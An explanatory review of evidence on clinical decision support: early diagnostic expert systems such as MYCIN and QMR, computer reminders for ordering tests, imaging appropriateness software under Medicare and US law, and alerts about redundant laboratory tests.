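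Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, compared all three and a fourth program, Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis was listed in 52% to 71% of cases, and 19% to 37% of the listed diseases were relevant. On average, the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had suggested, but each program added about two per case that the experts had not thought of and accepted as relevant. A doctor could therefore gain something from the list, but had to pick out the useful entries from a larger number of irrelevant ones.

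Friedman and colleagues tested whether people could do that sorting. Their 216 participants came from three academic medical centres; a third were senior medical students and the rest were residents and faculty. Each worked through nine difficult written cases, first alone and then with either QMR or Iliad. Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the system and 45.4% afterwards.

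Consultation put the correct diagnosis on the participant's list in 12% of cases, but in 6% the participant dropped a correct diagnosis they had listed beforehand, for a net gain of about six percentage points. Students gained most, and QMR helped more than Iliad. Because participants first assessed each case without the system, some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the same case, and the study design cannot separate that from the system's effect.

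Iliad and QMR could both suggest next steps in a patient's work-up, but both studies scored only the diagnoses. In a written case, a participant cannot order a suggested test and see the result.

Elkin and colleagues (2010) gave residents on a teaching hospital's general medicine wards access to DXplain. They compared 564 diagnostically challenging admissions from the fourth to sixth months of access with 1,173 from the six months before access began. The cost of care was $990 lower per admission in the later period. That fits the idea that an early, broad differential diagnosis avoids unnecessary tests and days in hospital, but ward costs can change for many reasons over a year, and the study had no concurrent comparison group without the program. The main comparison was of costs, so it does not establish whether residents ordered better tests.

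DXplain lasted longer than the others, mainly in medical schools. By 2005 more than 33,000 people had used it, though that number doesn't show how often they consulted it about real patients. Researchers were still testing it in 2025. Students have time to type in a case, and a long list of possible diseases is useful to someone still learning which ones to consider. Friedman and colleagues also saw the larger gain among students as a sign that these programs might be most useful in education.

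### The abdominal pain program from Leeds

The strongest evidence that doctors would use such a program comes from Britain. At Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program for sudden severe abdominal pain, where the urgent question is whether to operate. It used Bayes' rule to compare a short list of diseases, based on findings from the patient's history and examination. In their 1972 trial on 304 patients, the program diagnosed 91.8% of cases correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case.

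In 1986, Adams and colleagues reported a much larger study of eight hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared periods before and after doctors had the computer. Doctors used it in 75.1% of possible cases, more than twice the average uptake that Kouri and colleagues later found. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half.

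These are large effects on things that matter to patients, and no other program in this section has comparable results. The before-and-after design weakens this evidence. Doctors also had to record their findings in a standard way for the computer, so some of the gain may have come from examining patients more systematically. Despite these results, the program did not become a normal part of emergency care.

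### Which explanation fits?

People have blamed the low use of early diagnostic expert systems on slow data entry, poor fit with clinical work, inaccuracy, fear of lawsuits, professional resistance and cost. The evidence supports some of these explanations much better than others.

| Program | What the doctor had to do | Clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Answer questions for up to an hour, retyping laboratory results | None in routine care |
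| INTERNIST-1 | Type in a whole case in a special vocabulary, 60 to 90 minutes | Research only |
| QMR | Type in findings; seconds for a simple query, longer for a full case | Several hundred subscribers at its peak |
| ONCOCIN | Fill in an on-screen form in place of a paper one, 5 to 7 minutes | Limited use in one clinic |
| Leeds program | Record standard findings for one urgent complaint | 75% of possible cases during the 1986 study |

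The best-supported explanations for low use are the work of entering data and poor fit with clinical work. The two programs that doctors used as part of ordinary care each dealt with one recurring situation and asked for data that the doctor was collecting anyway. Alper describes two enthusiasts who made QMR work in their practices, both of whom had found ways around the typing. One gave patients a questionnaire in the waiting room, and the other built QMR into his own electronic records. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, argues that the usual complaint that no diagnostic system is in widespread use is misleading, because simple diagnostic aids had by then become common. One example is an electrocardiograph that prints an interpretation beside the heart tracing, since its data come straight from the patient.

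MYCIN matched the specialists and had no users, so inaccuracy cannot be the reason. Inaccuracy probably did reduce use of the general programs, because a modest benefit makes a long consultation hard to justify. In an interview published by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a promoter of a rival program estimated that data entry for the older systems took 20 to 40 minutes. Friedman and colleagues found a net gain of 5.9 cases per 100, so a doctor would need about 17 consultations, or roughly six to eleven hours of typing, to get one more correct diagnosis onto a list. This calculation is rough and relies on a competitor's estimate of the time. But Friedman and colleagues chose difficult cases, and the benefit for ordinary patients would presumably be smaller.

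There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept doctors from using the early systems. Yu and colleagues described the legal implications as an open question in 1979, but MYCIN's builders did not list them among their reasons for keeping it out of the clinic. Doctors at Leeds and in the Stanford cancer clinic used their programs while that question was still open.

The role of professional resistance is harder to judge. The Stanford group had believed that doctors rejected purely statistical programs because these could not explain their reasoning. When the group surveyed physicians after a course on medical AI in 1980, along with others from the surrounding area, the respondents rated explanation as the most important requirement. Yet MYCIN could explain its reasoning and went unused, while doctors in eight British hospitals consulted a statistical program in three-quarters of possible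 cases. Doctors' stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to which programs they would use. MYCIN's disuse is better explained by a milder form of resistance, in which doctors see no need for help with decisions they make every day, than by hostility to computers.

Cost did more to end programs than to keep doctors from trying them. Students and residents had done much of the work on QMR's knowledge base without pay. Research agencies stopped funding the project once the work had become maintenance, and the company that took over had to pay for updates out of a few hundred subscriptions. Some kinds of knowledge went out of date faster than others. Miller found that the known findings of a typical disease changed by 1% to 3% a year, whereas MYCIN's advice on antibiotics was badly out of date within five years because new drugs had arrived. A program with few users did not bring in enough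 money for updates, and it lost users when it was not updated. DXplain stayed with the hospital laboratory that built it and did not depend on sales in the same way.

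## Do clinicians order the tests that computers suggest?

Clinicians order more tests when a computer suggests them, but usually not many more. In a few early experiments at one institution, reminders roughly doubled the share of needed actions that doctors took. Across 30 later and larger trials of on-screen advice about tests, an average of about one extra patient in every 15 got a recommended test.

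Reminders spared doctors the typing that the consultation programs had required, so the remaining question was whether doctors would act on the advice.

### McDonald's reminders in Indiana

The rule about diuretics and potassium was one of 390 that McDonald used in his 1976 study, most of them about conditions that drugs treat or cause. The rules ran on the Regenstrief Medical Record System, an early computerised record in Indiana. When a patient's data matched a rule, the computer printed a suggestion on a report and on the form that the doctor filled in at the visit. Tang explains in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* that some suggestions were to check a symptom, and others to order a test or change a treatment.

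McDonald studied nine physicians in two groups. One group received the reminders for about two months while the other worked without them, and then the groups swapped. The physicians took the right action in 51% of 327 events with a reminder and 22% of 385 events without one, so the reminders added about 29 percentage points.

Third-year trainees did not respond significantly more often than first-year trainees. With only nine doctors, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but McDonald concluded that many of the omissions came from human limits in processing data and had little to do with poor training. He later tested whether showing doctors the evidence would help, as it should if they failed to act because they doubted the advice. In *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) added references to the medical literature to some reminders and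 kept copies of the articles nearby. The references did not significantly raise the response rate, and the doctors read none of the articles. Forgetfulness could explain these results, but a lack of time could explain them equally well.

The crossover figures combine tests and treatments. *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* (McDonald, 1976) reports a second experiment from the same year that separated them. In a diabetes clinic, doctors ordered an overdue test in 36% of cases with a reminder and 11% without. They made a suggested treatment change in 28% of cases with a reminder and 13% without.

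*Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) reports the largest of these early trials, a two-year study that randomised 115 residents (doctors in training) to receive reminders or not. The computer applied 1,490 rules written by physicians and found reasons for about six different actions for each of 12,467 patients. The actions included mammograms and tests for hidden blood in stool, but also vaccinations and weight-loss diets. Residents who received reminders responded to 49% of these indications, compared with 29% for the others.

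McDonald and colleagues also recorded which actions the residents intended to take in which situations. These intentions accounted for about a third of the variation in responses among residents who received reminders, but did not predict responses among the others. Without a reminder, a resident who believed in mammography was apparently no more likely to order a mammogram than one who did not. This is the best evidence for McDonald's view that doctors mostly forget. It also suggests that reminders, if they work by turning intentions into orders, will do much less when the doctor disagrees with the advice.

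The fourth experiment gave the advice while doctors were entering orders. A corollary order is a test or treatment that should accompany another order. For example, the antifungal drug amphotericin can damage the kidneys, so patients who receive it need regular blood tests of kidney function. *A randomized trial of "corollary orders" to prevent errors of omission* (Overhage, Tierney and colleagues, 1997) covered 87 such trigger orders on a hospital ward in Indiana. When a doctor entered one, the computer displayed a completed companion order, which the doctor accepted or rejected with a single keystroke. Over six months, the 48 physicians who received the suggestions placed the companion orders 46.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the 41 physicians in the control group.

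| Study | Action counted | With reminders | Without | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, crossover | Tests, findings and treatments | 51% | 22% | 29 |
| McDonald, diabetes clinic | Overdue tests | 36% | 11% | 25 |
| McDonald and colleagues, two-year trial | Tests and preventive care | 49% | 29% | 20 |
| Overhage and colleagues | Companion orders | 46.3% | 21.9% | 24 |

Even with a reminder, doctors left about half or more of the suggested actions undone. Some of those refusals may have been sensible. Overhage and colleagues noted that physicians readily accepted some companion orders and rejected others, rather than responding the same way each time. Kaushal and Bates (2001) pointed out in a review for the US government, *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, that omitting many of these companion orders would have no clear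 effect on the patient, such as daily stool tests for patients on the blood thinner heparin and hearing tests for patients on the antibiotic vancomycin.

### Counting successes

Roshanov and colleagues reviewed 35 randomised trials available by January 2010, of which 33 gave usable results on test ordering. They counted a system as a success if it produced a statistically significant improvement in at least half of the test-ordering outcomes. A statistically significant improvement is one that would seldom arise by chance if the system had no effect. By this standard, 18 of the 33 systems improved testing.

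| Purpose of the recommended tests | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 5 of 6 |
| Monitoring a treatment | 5 of 8 |
| Monitoring a disease | 6 of 17 |
| Other or mixed | 3 of 3 |

The rows add up to 34 because one trial, of a system for managing high cholesterol, appears twice. Doctors in that trial improved their checks for drug side effects but did not measure cholesterol more often, and Roshanov and colleagues left the trial out of the overall 18.

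The numbers are too small to conclude that computers are better at prompting diagnostic tests than routine monitoring. If purpose made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 5 of 6 and 6 of 17 would turn up by chance about once in 15 comparisons. The diagnosis group was also mixed. One system prompted bone scans after a fracture, another aimed to reduce laboratory tests for sore throats, and a third, the 1984 Indiana system, mostly recommended screening.

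The larger problem is that a count of successes ignores the size of the effect. Suppose a reminder raises testing from 40% to 50% in a trial with 100 patients in each group. That result is not statistically significant, so the system counts as a failure. Another reminder raises testing from 40% to 42% in a trial with 10,000 patients in each group. That result is significant, so this system counts as a success, although its gain is one-fifth as large.

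The actual trials contain similar oddities. Demakis (2000) tested reminders about 13 standards of care on 275 residents at 12 US Veterans Affairs medical centres. With reminders, 58.8% of patients had received all the care that applied to them by their last visit, compared with 53.5% without. This gain of about five points and the 20-point gain in Indiana each count as one success. The 24-point gain from corollary orders does not count, because Overhage and colleagues published no separate statistical comparison for tests.

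Counting can also understate the effects of these systems. Only 13 of the 35 trials had test ordering as a main outcome, so many of the others may have had too few patients to detect a real change. Roshanov and colleagues suspected that the results could also overstate the effects, because at least one author had helped to develop the system in 29 of the 35 trials, and developers may be slower to publish a failure.

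### How large is the gain?

A research group based mainly in Toronto and Ottawa used a more useful measure, the gain in percentage points. Its first review, published in 2010, covered 28 trials of on-screen reminders for any purpose. In the 13 comparisons of test ordering, the median gain was 3.8 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.4 to 16.3. In most of the trials with a target set in advance, the target was at least 10 points.

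The group then repeated the analysis with trials published up to August 2019. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). For test ordering, the average increase across 30 trials was 6.8 points (4.9 to 8.6).

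The rise from 3.8 to 6.8 does not show that the systems had improved, because 3.8 is a median, which is unaffected by how large the biggest gains were, and 6.8 is a weighted average, which a few very large gains can pull up. Kwan and colleagues compared trials published before 2009 with later ones and found no significant difference. In *What I have learned about clinical decision support systems*, Kwan (2020) writes that the number of studies had nearly quadrupled in a decade and that she was surprised to find the main result essentially unchanged.

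A gain of 6.8 percentage points means that about one more patient gets the test for every 15 who are eligible. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the test and on how much the other prompts annoy clinicians. For cancer screening across a whole population, Kwan and colleagues consider even a small gain useful. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, and a typical system would raise that to only about 45%.

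The average is also a weak guide to any one system. Kwan and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between trials was more than chance would produce. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. Statisticians usually advise against averaging results that differ this much, but the group did so partly to make the point that more than a hundred trials had not revealed when these systems work. Gains were larger in trials in children's medicine and in trials that started with low rates of recommended care, but accounting for both factors barely reduced the variation.

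Patients' health changed very little. In 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether a patient reached a blood pressure target or had a blood clot, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. An improvement this small is plausible even if a system increases testing. If 5.8 more patients in every 100 get a test, the result changes treatment for one in five of them, and the new treatment helps a third of those, then about 0.4 more patients per 100 benefit. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of patients to detect such a small difference reliably, and the median trial in the review had 2,237.

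In an editorial accompanying the review, Sarkar and Samal called current performance "disappointing" and urged a change of direction. They added that a review restricted to controlled trials may have missed newer systems that hospitals could not easily randomise. Kwan and colleagues expected machine learning to face the same limit, because its output must still reach busy doctors through alerts. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. A model that identified the right patients more accurately could give doctors a better reason to respond, and the average of 5.8 points includes many crude alerts.

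### When nobody uses the advice

A trial may report that a system made no difference because a step between the software and the order failed, or because clinicians were already ordering the test for nearly everyone. A hospital would respond differently to each cause, but comparing testing rates alone cannot show which one applies.

Uptake data would help answer this question, but few studies report them. A reporting guideline published in 2011 included uptake among the items researchers should report, but Kouri and colleagues found little sign of improvement. Of the studies published by the end of that year, 11.9% reported uptake, compared with 13.2% of later studies.

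Low uptake could partly explain the small average gains. If clinicians use a system on 34% of occasions, the average in that review, and the system has no effect on the others, an overall gain of 5.8 points implies a gain of about 17 points when they use it. That would be respectable and fairly close to the early Indiana results.

The calculation is only an illustration. The two averages come from different sets of trials, and clinicians who choose to use a system are probably more willing than others to change their practice, so pushing everyone to use it would not produce 17 points overall. Kouri and colleagues also suggest that a doctor may remember advice given for one patient when treating the next. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured how much results improve when uptake rises.

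If a trial finds no effect and uptake was only 10%, the result is evidence about how the hospital delivered the advice but little evidence about the advice itself. The same result with 90% uptake is much stronger evidence that the recommendations were unconvincing or unnecessary. The distinction matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system as it stands, because it should expect the same low uptake.

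Asking clinicians whether suggestions changed their ordering is a poor substitute for measuring what they order. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of reminders for HIV testing in which 78% of users felt that the suggestions had affected how they ordered the test, although the testing rate had not measurably changed.

### Why were the early gains so large?

The Indiana doctors gained 20 to 29 percentage points, three to five times the later average of 5.8. Part of the gap exists because they had more room to improve. Without reminders, they took 11% to 29% of the recommended actions, while the median starting rate in the trials that Kwan and colleagues collected was 29% before 2009 and 45% from 2009 onwards.

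Comparing odds instead of percentage points adjusts for some of this difference, but the early effects remain much larger. Reminders multiplied the odds that a doctor would act by between 2.4 and 4.6 in the four Indiana experiments, compared with 1.43 in the pooled analysis by Kwan and colleagues and 1.24 in the Veterans Affairs trial. The larger early effects are consistent with Kwan and colleagues' finding that publication year made no difference, because they split their trials at 2009 and counted only on-screen advice, which leaves out McDonald's printed reminders of 1976.

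The people who built the Indiana systems also worked where they were used. McDonald was an author of all four studies, and physicians had written the rules of the 1984 system. The residents' intentions predicted which reminders they followed, and Tang thought doctors had accepted the computer easily because it reminded them of things they already meant to do. Standards chosen for 12 medical centres are less likely to match what each resident intends, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

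In 2001, Kaushal and Bates noted that six of the eight individual studies they reviewed came from three institutions, each with a sophisticated system it had developed itself. They doubted whether a less committed hospital would benefit as much from a system bought off the shelf. The 2010 review partly supported them, because trials at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, another pioneer, had a median gain of 16.8 points, compared with 3.0 elsewhere. But a later review by the same group, with many more trials, found no link between the size of the gain and particular institutions or mature home-grown systems. Trials on software from Epic, a commercial supplier, reported gains 3.8 points larger than the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

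The effect of reminders may also fade. In the Veterans Affairs trial, the benefit declined over the 17 months even though the reminders continued. McDonald's crossover study gave each group reminders for only about two months, perhaps too short for doctors to start ignoring them. The 1984 trial doesn't fit this explanation well, because its residents with reminders were still 20 points ahead over two years. Training level doesn't explain why the two longer trials differed, since both studied residents.

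Small studies may have exaggerated the effect. Those with dull results attract little attention, so the ones people remember tend to have striking results. Kwan and colleagues found gains 3.7 points larger in trials with fewer patients than the median, though the difference shrank to 2.4 points and became uncertain after they adjusted for other features. In their data, trials run by the system's developers did no better than others, which weakens the suspicion that developers' enthusiasm or selective publication accounts for most of the early success.

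Each of these factors seems to explain a few points at most, and together they may not explain the whole gap. The number of competing messages a doctor receives may also matter. McDonald's residents in 1976 presumably received computer advice from one source, on paper, about the patient in front of them, whereas a doctor today may see prompts from several systems in a single visit. Only 14 of the 122 trials that Kwan and colleagues analysed reported another decision support system running at the same time, and those 14 showed gains no smaller than the others. But testing this explanation requires knowing how many alerts each doctor was already receiving, which few trials recorded.

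## What happens when the advice is to order fewer or different tests?

Reminders to add a test usually increase testing slightly. Advice to drop a scan or order a different one has had less effect. In the larger imaging studies, it brought orders only slightly closer to published guidance, at most, and hardly changed how many scans patients had. Software has been more effective at discouraging unneeded laboratory tests.

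Scans have attracted most of the attention because they are expensive and some expose patients to radiation. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, cite estimates that as much as 30% of diagnostic imaging in the United States is unnecessary. They report that Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, spent more than $4 billion on CT, MRI and similar scans in 2014.

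### How software scores a request for a scan

Appropriate use criteria are published ratings of how well each imaging test suits a clinical situation. A committee of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body of US radiologists, agrees on a score from 1 to 9 for each combination of a scan and a reason for ordering it. The European Society of Radiology adapted these ratings for its own system, the ESR iGuide. A score of 7 to 9 means "usually appropriate", 4 to 6 "may be appropriate" and 1 to 3 "usually not appropriate" (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*).

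Doyle and colleagues describe how this worked at Aurora Health Care, a large health system in Wisconsin. A clinician picked a scan from one list, such as a CT of the head, and a reason from another, such as "headache". The EHR sent both, along with the patient's age and sex, to a program called ACR Select, which returned the score within a second or two. A head CT scored 3 for "headache" and 9 for "thunderclap headache", a sudden and very severe pain that can mean bleeding around the brain.

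If the scan scored below 7 and an alternative scored higher, a best practice advisory appeared. It showed the score in red, yellow or green, up to seven alternatives with their scores, and a link to the evidence. The clinician could keep the order, cancel it or choose an alternative. The alert was a soft stop, because the original order stood if the clinician selected nothing.

The committee's score, like the Wells score for blood clots in the lung, reflects benefits and harms weighed in advance, but it uses less information about the patient. ACR Select did not estimate a pre-test probability, and its score applied to a typical patient of that age and sex with that complaint. So a doctor who has examined the patient may have a good reason to order a scan that scores 3.

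### Promising early studies and the Medicare demonstration

Doyle and colleagues mention several early before-and-after studies in which scans rated likely inappropriate fell by 50% to 80%. Goldzweig and colleagues (2015), in *Electronic Health Record-Based Interventions for Improving Appropriate Diagnostic Imaging*, reviewed 23 studies published up to September 2014 and concluded that decision support moderately improved the appropriateness of imaging (effect size 0.49) and slightly reduced its use (0.13). Systems with a hard stop, which made the clinician consult someone else before overriding the advice, seemed to do better. But only three of the 23 studies were randomised, and few had looked for harm, such as clinicians ordering fewer of the scans that patients needed.

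Medicare began a much larger test, the two-year Medicare Imaging Demonstration, in October 2011. It was an alternative to prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a scan beforehand. The *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers 3,916 physicians who placed 139,757 orders for 12 common types of scan through five participating organisations. For the first six months, the software rated their orders but did not show them the ratings. For the next 18 months, it displayed the ratings. Physicians had to consult the software, but they could still order whatever they wanted and had no financial reason to order more or fewer scans.

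The software could rate only 35% of the orders. Sometimes no guideline covered the patient's situation, and sometimes the physician had not entered the exact combination of details needed to match one. Physicians or their staff could spend two or three minutes entering an order only to read that it was "not covered by guidelines".

Among rated orders, the share rated appropriate rose at four of the five organisations. CMS declined to call this an improvement, because the share of unrated orders was changing too. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software rates 40 of 100 orders, 28 of them (70%) as appropriate. If physicians then describe six of the other 12 patients in a way that the software can't match to a guideline, it rates 34 orders, 28 of them (82%) as appropriate, although every patient gets the same scan as before. CMS found something like this at some organisations, where the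 overall chance of an appropriate rating fell while the chance of no rating rose.

Physicians in two of the five organisations in the demonstration ordered one or two fewer scans per 100 patients than similar physicians outside it. Those in the other three organisations showed no significant change.

Physicians liked the aim of the demonstration more than the software. They reported that ordering a scan took 7.2 minutes, up from 3.9. They would have preferred guidance while deciding what to order, rather than a judgment afterwards. Leaders of the participating organisations also distrusted the guidelines, many of which rested on expert opinion. One organisation estimated that 20% to 30% of the guidelines conflicted with its own standards of care. In a statement from RAND (2015), which evaluated the demonstration, lead author Peter Hussey called the rise in appropriate ratings promising and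 said the many unrated orders left room for better tools.

### What the randomised trials found

Aurora tried to avoid unrated orders by not letting clinicians type a reason in their own words, and the software scored more than three-quarters of high-cost scans. Doyle and colleagues randomised 3,511 clinicians to see the alerts or not for a year from December 2016, while the software scored both groups' orders.

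Clinicians without alerts ordered an average of 17 scans that would have triggered one. Those with alerts ordered 1.1 fewer of these scans, a 6% reduction (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.1 fewer). They also ordered 1.7 fewer high-cost scans in total, from about 108 per clinician, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The alerts were not really aimed at reducing the total, since 69% of them offered at least one other high-cost scan as an alternative. The 6% reduction is credible because the trial was large and randomised, and it is far smaller than the 50% to 80% reductions in some of the before-and-after studies.

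Palen and colleagues, in Colorado, used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians switch to the new system at different times until all have it. The groups still waiting for the system show any trend that would have occurred without it. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* reports that the share of CT and MRI orders rated appropriate rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, and the number of scans ordered each month did not change significantly.

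The MIDAS trial tested the ESR iGuide in 26 departments at three German university hospitals. Inappropriate requests fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in the departments that received advice and from 6.3% to 5.2% in those that did not (Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests*). The trial found no significant effect. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*, few physicians changed their original request, and the number of requests, radiation exposure and costs did not differ noticeably either.

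More than 92% of the scored requests in MIDAS were already acceptable, which left little room for improvement. A 6% relative reduction, like the one at Aurora, would have lowered the inappropriate share by less than half a percentage point, too little for the trial to detect, so the two results are compatible. Doctors in the control departments also had to choose a reason from a list, which may have made them think harder about the request, although nobody tested this.

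Kroencke and colleagues had allowed two months to put the software into the trial hospitals, but it took 26. A fourth hospital let doctors type their reasons for a scan in their own words, and the software could score only about 16% of the requests there, so the team dropped that hospital from the trial. At the other three, 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests had no score. The software's list lacked common reasons for a scan, such as a check after an operation, and at first it had no ratings for monitoring cancer. According to Morton's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*, all the participating departments chose to stop using the system when the trial ended.

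Advice takes up clinicians' time even when they are free to ignore it. *The Costs and Benefits of Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that 1% of imaging alerts at one US academic centre led to a changed order. The typical alert took 12 seconds to load and stayed on screen for two seconds. Altogether, clinicians spent 38 minutes on alerts for each order that changed.

Studies of tools for a single clinical question have found larger effects, but these studies were weaker. In *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, an emergency department built a decision rule for children with head injuries into its software, and the share who had a CT scan fell from 27% to 19%. But staff completed the tool for only a quarter of the children. To account for the whole fall, it would have had to lower the scanning rate among those children by about 32 percentage points,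 which is possible only if staff used it mainly for children they were already inclined to scan. Otherwise, other changes in the department must have contributed to the fall.

### Does a better score mean fewer needless scans?

A better average score is weak evidence that clinicians are ordering fewer needless scans, because skipping a scan is only one of several ways to improve the score.

| Clinician's response to a low score | Effect on the average score | Number of scans |
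|---|---|---|
| Cancels the scan | Rises | One fewer |
| Orders a better-rated scan instead | Rises | Same |
| Enters a more precise reason, which is true | Rises | Same |
| Enters a reason that scores well but is untrue | Rises | Same |
| Enters a reason that the software cannot rate | Rises, as the order drops out | Same |

Switching to a better-rated scan can still help the patient, for instance by replacing a CT with an examination that uses no radiation. Changing only the reason entered for the scan does not affect the patient's care. Researchers call this "indication gaming" when the doctor does it to get a better score, but some changes are honest corrections. A doctor in a hurry may pick "headache" for a patient with a thunderclap headache and correct the entry when the alert appears, in which case the first score was wrong and the scan was justified all along.

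CMS warned that users might learn which entries always produced an appropriate rating. Doyle and colleagues checked for this by comparing the reasons that clinicians with and without alerts entered for all their high-cost scans, and found no significant difference. They describe their test as limited. The total effect of the alerts was about one scan per 100 that a clinician ordered, so the overall mix of reasons would have barely changed even if clinicians had ordered all of those scans anyway and entered a different reason. The modest fall in low-scoring orders could therefore reflect scans that were avoided, replaced, ordered under a different reason, or some mixture of these.

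Clinicians can follow the guidance more closely and still order more imaging. Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, randomised clinicians at an urgent care centre to receive advice based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a short checklist for deciding whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Those who received the advice followed the rules more often and used more ankle X-rays. That may be good care if some patients would otherwise have missed an X-ray they needed, but it would disappoint a hospital that bought the software to reduce imaging.

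A more convincing evaluation would count all scans, including those the software could not rate. It would also have doctors check a sample of charts against the reasons entered, without knowing which patients' clinicians had seen alerts. The Doyle and Palen trials and MIDAS counted scans this way and found no clear change. Even a fall in the number of scans would not show that ordering had improved, because some of the scans not done might have been useful.

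### The US law that required the advice

The Protecting Access to Medicare Act (PAMA) became law in April 2014, before the results of the Medicare demonstration were widely known. It required clinicians to consult approved decision support containing appropriate use criteria before ordering advanced imaging for Medicare patients, but it did not require them to follow the advice. Medicare would pay for the scan only if they had consulted it.

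The requirement was due to start in 2017, but the date had moved to January 2020 by the time Doyle and colleagues published their trial. Health Imaging's *CDS improves imaging order appropriateness, study shows* later gave January 2021. Enforcement was the main difficulty. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), Medicare planned to check for a consultation when it processed the bill, so the imaging centre would have borne most of the penalty if the ordering physician had not done the consultation. In its payment rules for 2024, CMS paused the programme and withdrew the regulations, although PAMA remained law.

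The Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act would revive the programme in a different form. Ordering clinicians would attest that they had consulted the criteria, and Medicare would audit them afterwards instead of checking each claim as it arrived. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the bill in 2025 with the support of the American College of Radiology (2025), and a House version followed that October. In June 2026, Baugh (2026) suggested in *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* that it might pass as part of a wider reform of physicians' pay. On July 14, members of the House introduced such a reform, the Patients First Act, which includes the ROOT Act (AuntMinnie, *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*).

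Supporters expect it to save money. The American College of Radiology (2026) cites a projection that Medicare would save about $2 billion over ten years and patients roughly $1.5 billion. The Medicare saving averages $200 million a year, or about 5% of the programme's 2014 spending on high-cost imaging. Doyle and colleagues' results are consistent with anything from a 5% fall in such scans to a 2% rise, and their best estimate is a fall of less than 2%. The projection is therefore at the optimistic end of the best trial evidence. The comparison is rough, since spending has changed since 2014, fewer scans would mean less follow-up care, and audits might make clinicians take the advice more seriously. The College has an interest in the outcome, because its committee writes the criteria that some of the approved software uses.

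### Repeated and unneeded laboratory tests

A computer can recognise a repeated blood test much more easily than an unnecessary scan. The earlier result and its date are already in the record, so advice about a repeated test does not depend on the doctor's reason for ordering it.

*A randomized trial of a computer-based intervention to reduce utilization of redundant laboratory tests* (Bates and colleagues, 1999) covered all inpatients at a large teaching hospital for 15 weeks. When a doctor ordered a test that seemed to come too soon after the last one, the computer displayed a reminder. Doctors cancelled 69% of these orders, whereas Yale clinicians gave up a *C. difficile* test in only a quarter of interactions, probably because it is easier to accept that a result already exists than that a test was a poor idea.

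The 69% overstates the benefit because many redundant tests were not performed even without reminders. The laboratory performed 51% of the redundant tests ordered in the control group and 27% of those ordered with reminders, so the reminders prevented about 24 tests for every 100 redundant orders.

The estimated saving was just $35,000 a year in laboratory charges. More than half of the redundant tests the laboratory performed were not ordered by computer, the software checked only about half of the computer orders for redundancy, and doctors overrode nearly a third of the reminders. Multiplying the remaining shares (0.44 × 0.5 × 0.69) suggests that the system could stop only about 15 of every 100 redundant tests. Covering more orders would have helped much more than making the reminders more persuasive.

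The same approach has worked for scans. The review *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging* includes a before-and-after study at an academic hospital where doctors had to give a clinical justification to override an alert about a repeated CT. The requirement prevented one scan in 13.

Evidence on other kinds of advice about laboratory tests is more mixed. Main, Moxham and colleagues (2010), in *Computerised decision support systems in order communication*, judged that decision support had improved clinicians' performance in 15 of 24 studies of test ordering. Its effect on costs varied. In a Dutch study, spending on blood tests fell by 3% in clinics with the software and rose by 2% in the others, while in a Spanish study the yearly cost of laboratory tests per patient rose from €41.80 to €47.20. None of the four studies that checked whether cancelling or delaying tests had harmed patients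 found significant harm. Randomised trials published up to 2015 were too different to combine, but they suggested some improvement in how well clinicians followed guidance and little or no effect on patients' health. Systems covering several conditions seemed to do better than those covering one.

The strongest result comes from the ELMO trial by Delvaux and colleagues, which tested guideline-based test lists with 280 general practitioners in 72 Belgian practices. The lists appeared before the doctor had settled on an order, much as physicians in the Medicare demonstration had asked. Delvaux and colleagues also used a stricter measure than most. They divided the number of appropriate tests by all the tests ordered plus those the doctor should have ordered but did not, so a doctor could not score well simply by ordering very little.

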